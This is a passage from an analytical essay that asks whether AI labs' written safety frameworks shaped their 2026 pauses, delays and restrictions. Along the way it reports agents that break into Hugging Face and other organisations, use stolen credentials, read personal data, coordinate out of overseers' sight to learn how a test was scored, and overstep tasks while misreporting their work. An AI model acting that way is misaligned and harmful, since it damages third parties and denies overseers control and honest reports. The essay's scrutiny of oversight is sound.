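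Other motives could have contributed. Anthropic charged its partners five times as much for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.6, so the model was presumably expensive to run, and a company short of computing capacity might have limited its release anyway. Warning that a model is too dangerous to sell is also good advertising, although a lead of several months is a lot to give up for publicity.

The restriction did not fully work either. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. The Next Web includes the later public release in a timeline of what it calls the company's safety paradox.

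### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's models did serious damage before any release decision. They broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

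METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi writes that OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to a shared message board, and noticed only after the break-in.

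OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applied to these models, but it didn't deal properly with the danger that a model under test would attack someone else. Only "Critical" models needed the full safeguards during development, and OpenAI did not declare a model Critical until September. For models at the "High" level, the framework required protection against theft of the weights, but that is a different problem. A break-in at one company was also far below what the framework defined as severe harm.

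Safety tests can also be dangerous because testers remove safeguards to see everything a model can do. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were deliberately run without their usual hacking safeguards when they caused similar incidents. KTVU reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations. It also lists break-ins by models from Google and Meta.

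In Anthropic's case, the written instructions for the test required the internet connection to be off, but an outside testing partner left it on. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that one early model, faced with an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to a stranger's system. It then obtained more passwords, changed settings and read an individual's personal data. Sessions in these incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, long enough for someone to have noticed if anyone had been monitoring them live.

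The Pentagon requires someone to accept a risk before a test flight. That approach would suit such tests better than a rule that takes effect at release. The record could name one person who checks that the network is closed and another who watches the test and can stop it.

Both companies paused some training after the incidents. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. Axios adds that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. Those criteria were a written rule, but Anthropic introduced them after the damage. No one has pointed to an earlier rule that required the pause, so the incidents explain it better than the company's policy does.

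OpenAI's two-week pause of some training in August is harder to explain. Hindustan Times links the decision to Hugging Face, but OpenAI was also finding that its next model might cross the Critical threshold, which had been in its framework since April 2025.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's framework treats a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach this level, and had paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests,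 and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

This case passes the timing and citation tests because OpenAI had written the rule sixteen months earlier and used its terms to explain what it was doing. The delay and restrictions had some drawbacks for OpenAI, but it still released the model. Outsiders have to trust its judgement that the safeguards were good enough.

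The framework probably influenced how OpenAI restricted Astra, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the July break-in at Hugging Face, because Astra's assessment came within weeks of the break-in. Any company whose agents had just attacked another firm would hesitate to sell a model that was better at hacking, even without a threshold. The ChatGPT agent case in 2025 is evidence that the framework affects decisions, because OpenAI applied it to biological risks without an incident to prompt the company.

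OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in late September fits the framework less well, because the model's faults were overstepping its tasks and misreporting its work, neither of which corresponds to a capability threshold. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns.

A closer match is OpenAI's promise, after the GPT-4o update, to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch. The promise was more than a year old and covered the kind of fault the new model showed. If somebody at OpenAI invoked it in September, that would be a good example of a company learning from a failure. But OpenAI did not say which document set the "bar" that the model missed.

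Abandoning a planned release cost OpenAI sales and gave its rivals an opportunity. Regulators and the public were already watching its agents closely, which gave the company other reasons for caution. On the day the decision became public, Transluce, one of OpenAI's later assessors, described attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website, although it did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

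### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November Amodei announced three measures, which are easy to confuse:

- Anthropic would postpone pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January.
- It would hold back the general release of some new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research to make future models more capable.

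Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to a release, while Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* distinguishes the six-week training delay from the hold on a release. The release hold has no stated length. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". He did not say what the standard was or when the company had set it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it came before the decision. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one new model while it strengthened its monitoring.

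Anthropic planned to use the extra weeks for security and alignment (making models behave as people intend). Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to such projects and was moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models.

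Anthropic delayed training its latest AI model although no published rule required it to. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei as saying that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Amodei presented the measures as first steps towards the law he was proposing, and hoped to formalise them over time. The company therefore acted before it had a formal rule, whereas the test of timing requires the rule to come first.

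#### Did the delay happen?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. Anthropic also decides when its own security and alignment work is good enough.

In its share-sale prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect the weights from theft. This is some evidence in Anthropic's favor because a company can be sued over a false prospectus. For that reason, even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something.

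The prospectus supports the claim of a delay but weakens the impression that Anthropic made a new sacrifice on 30 November. If both documents describe the same delay, the company had decided on it at least five weeks before Amodei's essay, and presented it first as a business risk and then as leadership on safety. The prospectus mentions theft as a reason and the essay adds alignment, so Anthropic may have widened the purpose of the delay, or there may have been two delays.

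Protecting the weights also serves a company's commercial interests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports the prospectus's warning that training a frontier model can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars. A company that cared only about profit might postpone training if it thought a rival or a foreign government could steal the model.

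Outside evaluators could settle the question of dates. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have evaluators inside Anthropic. If the company let one of them see the original schedule and publish the date training begins, readers would no longer have to rely on the company's word.

#### What did it cost?

Amodei called six weeks substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a rival's AI could complete tasks about 27 per cent longer after six weeks. But Business Today reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research will continue, so the company can probably make up some of the lost progress.

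Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei first called for a slower pace, and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cites three sources who said in September that Anthropic was considering a launch to counter the success of GPT-6 Astra. This suggests that competition still strongly influenced the company's timing.

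However, Amodei had not promised to stop. Delaying training can be costly even while current products sell well, because it postpones future ones. Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

ABC News reports that the shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI, a company that compiles stock indexes, was adding them to its global ones. The rise therefore cannot show that the delay did the company no harm, or that investors welcomed it.

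The timing, 11 days after the stock market debut, made publicity a plausible motive. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would let in evaluators on its own but would otherwise pace its work only if the whole industry did. On that reading, the company did slightly more alone in November than it had led investors to expect.

#### Are 14 days enough?

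The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the waiting period hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that people would lose control after six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would then add 84 days, and only if nothing else advanced during them.

The true gain would probably be smaller, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would have made them 10 per cent faster, going without it for 14 days sets them back little more than one day. The wait gains more time only when the new model is a large improvement, which is also when the extra time would be most needed.

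Häggström thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should delay or stop, regardless of what its competitors do. Amodei called the wait an experiment and a "first small step", and wants the law to impose a longer wait on every frontier company. They disagree mainly about whether a company can reduce the danger by stopping alone.

Tech Trenches raises a more practical problem. Safety research is exempt from the wait, but Anthropic decides what counts as safety research and has not promised to publish a log of how its staff use the model. Research on how a model reasons might make the model both easier to monitor and more capable. An evaluator with access to the computing records could check a sample of jobs, which would make even a 14-day rule more useful as a trial for a longer one.

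thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself, but notes that circumstances sometimes force its hand in ways that are not obvious. That is a fair description of the November delay. It probably happened and probably cost something, but security, publicity and genuine concern about safety could each explain it, and no earlier written rule is known to have required it.

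### How the cases compare

The table shows, for each decision, whether the evidence supports the claim that a written rule influenced it. "Partly" under confirmation means outsiders can see some of what happened but rely on the company's account for the rest.

| Decision | Rule came first | Company cited it | Costly | Confirmed | Rivals fit less well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 tested in Bing, 2022 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
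| Gemini 2.5 Pro released before its model card, March 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o update launched, April 2025 | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Yes, though loosened days before | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview restricted, April 2026 | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Anthropic's training pause, summer 2026 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
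| GPT-6 Astra restricted, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September 2026 | Yes, if the 2025 promise applied | No | Yes | Partly | Unclear |
| Anthropic's measures of November 2026 | No | No | Partly | No | No |

None of the nine decisions clearly passes all five tests. In five cases a relevant rule existed before the decision, but in two of those the company launched anyway. Companies cited an earlier rule in only two cases, Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra, and both times they released the model with extra safeguards. The three decisions in which companies clearly gave up the most were the restriction of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's summer pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. No company publicly attributed any of these three to a threshold it had set in advance.

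As with environmental review, public cases also leave out plans that a rule changed before the formal decision. A team that wants to build an assistant to guide beginners through laboratory work with viruses might read the company's framework, expect a refusal and build something else. Outsiders would then see no delay. If this happens often, the nine cases understate the influence of written rules.

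Some breaches must also be missing from the record. OpenAI's directors did not hear about the test in India during a six-hour meeting, and might not have found out if an employee had not stopped one of them in the hallway.
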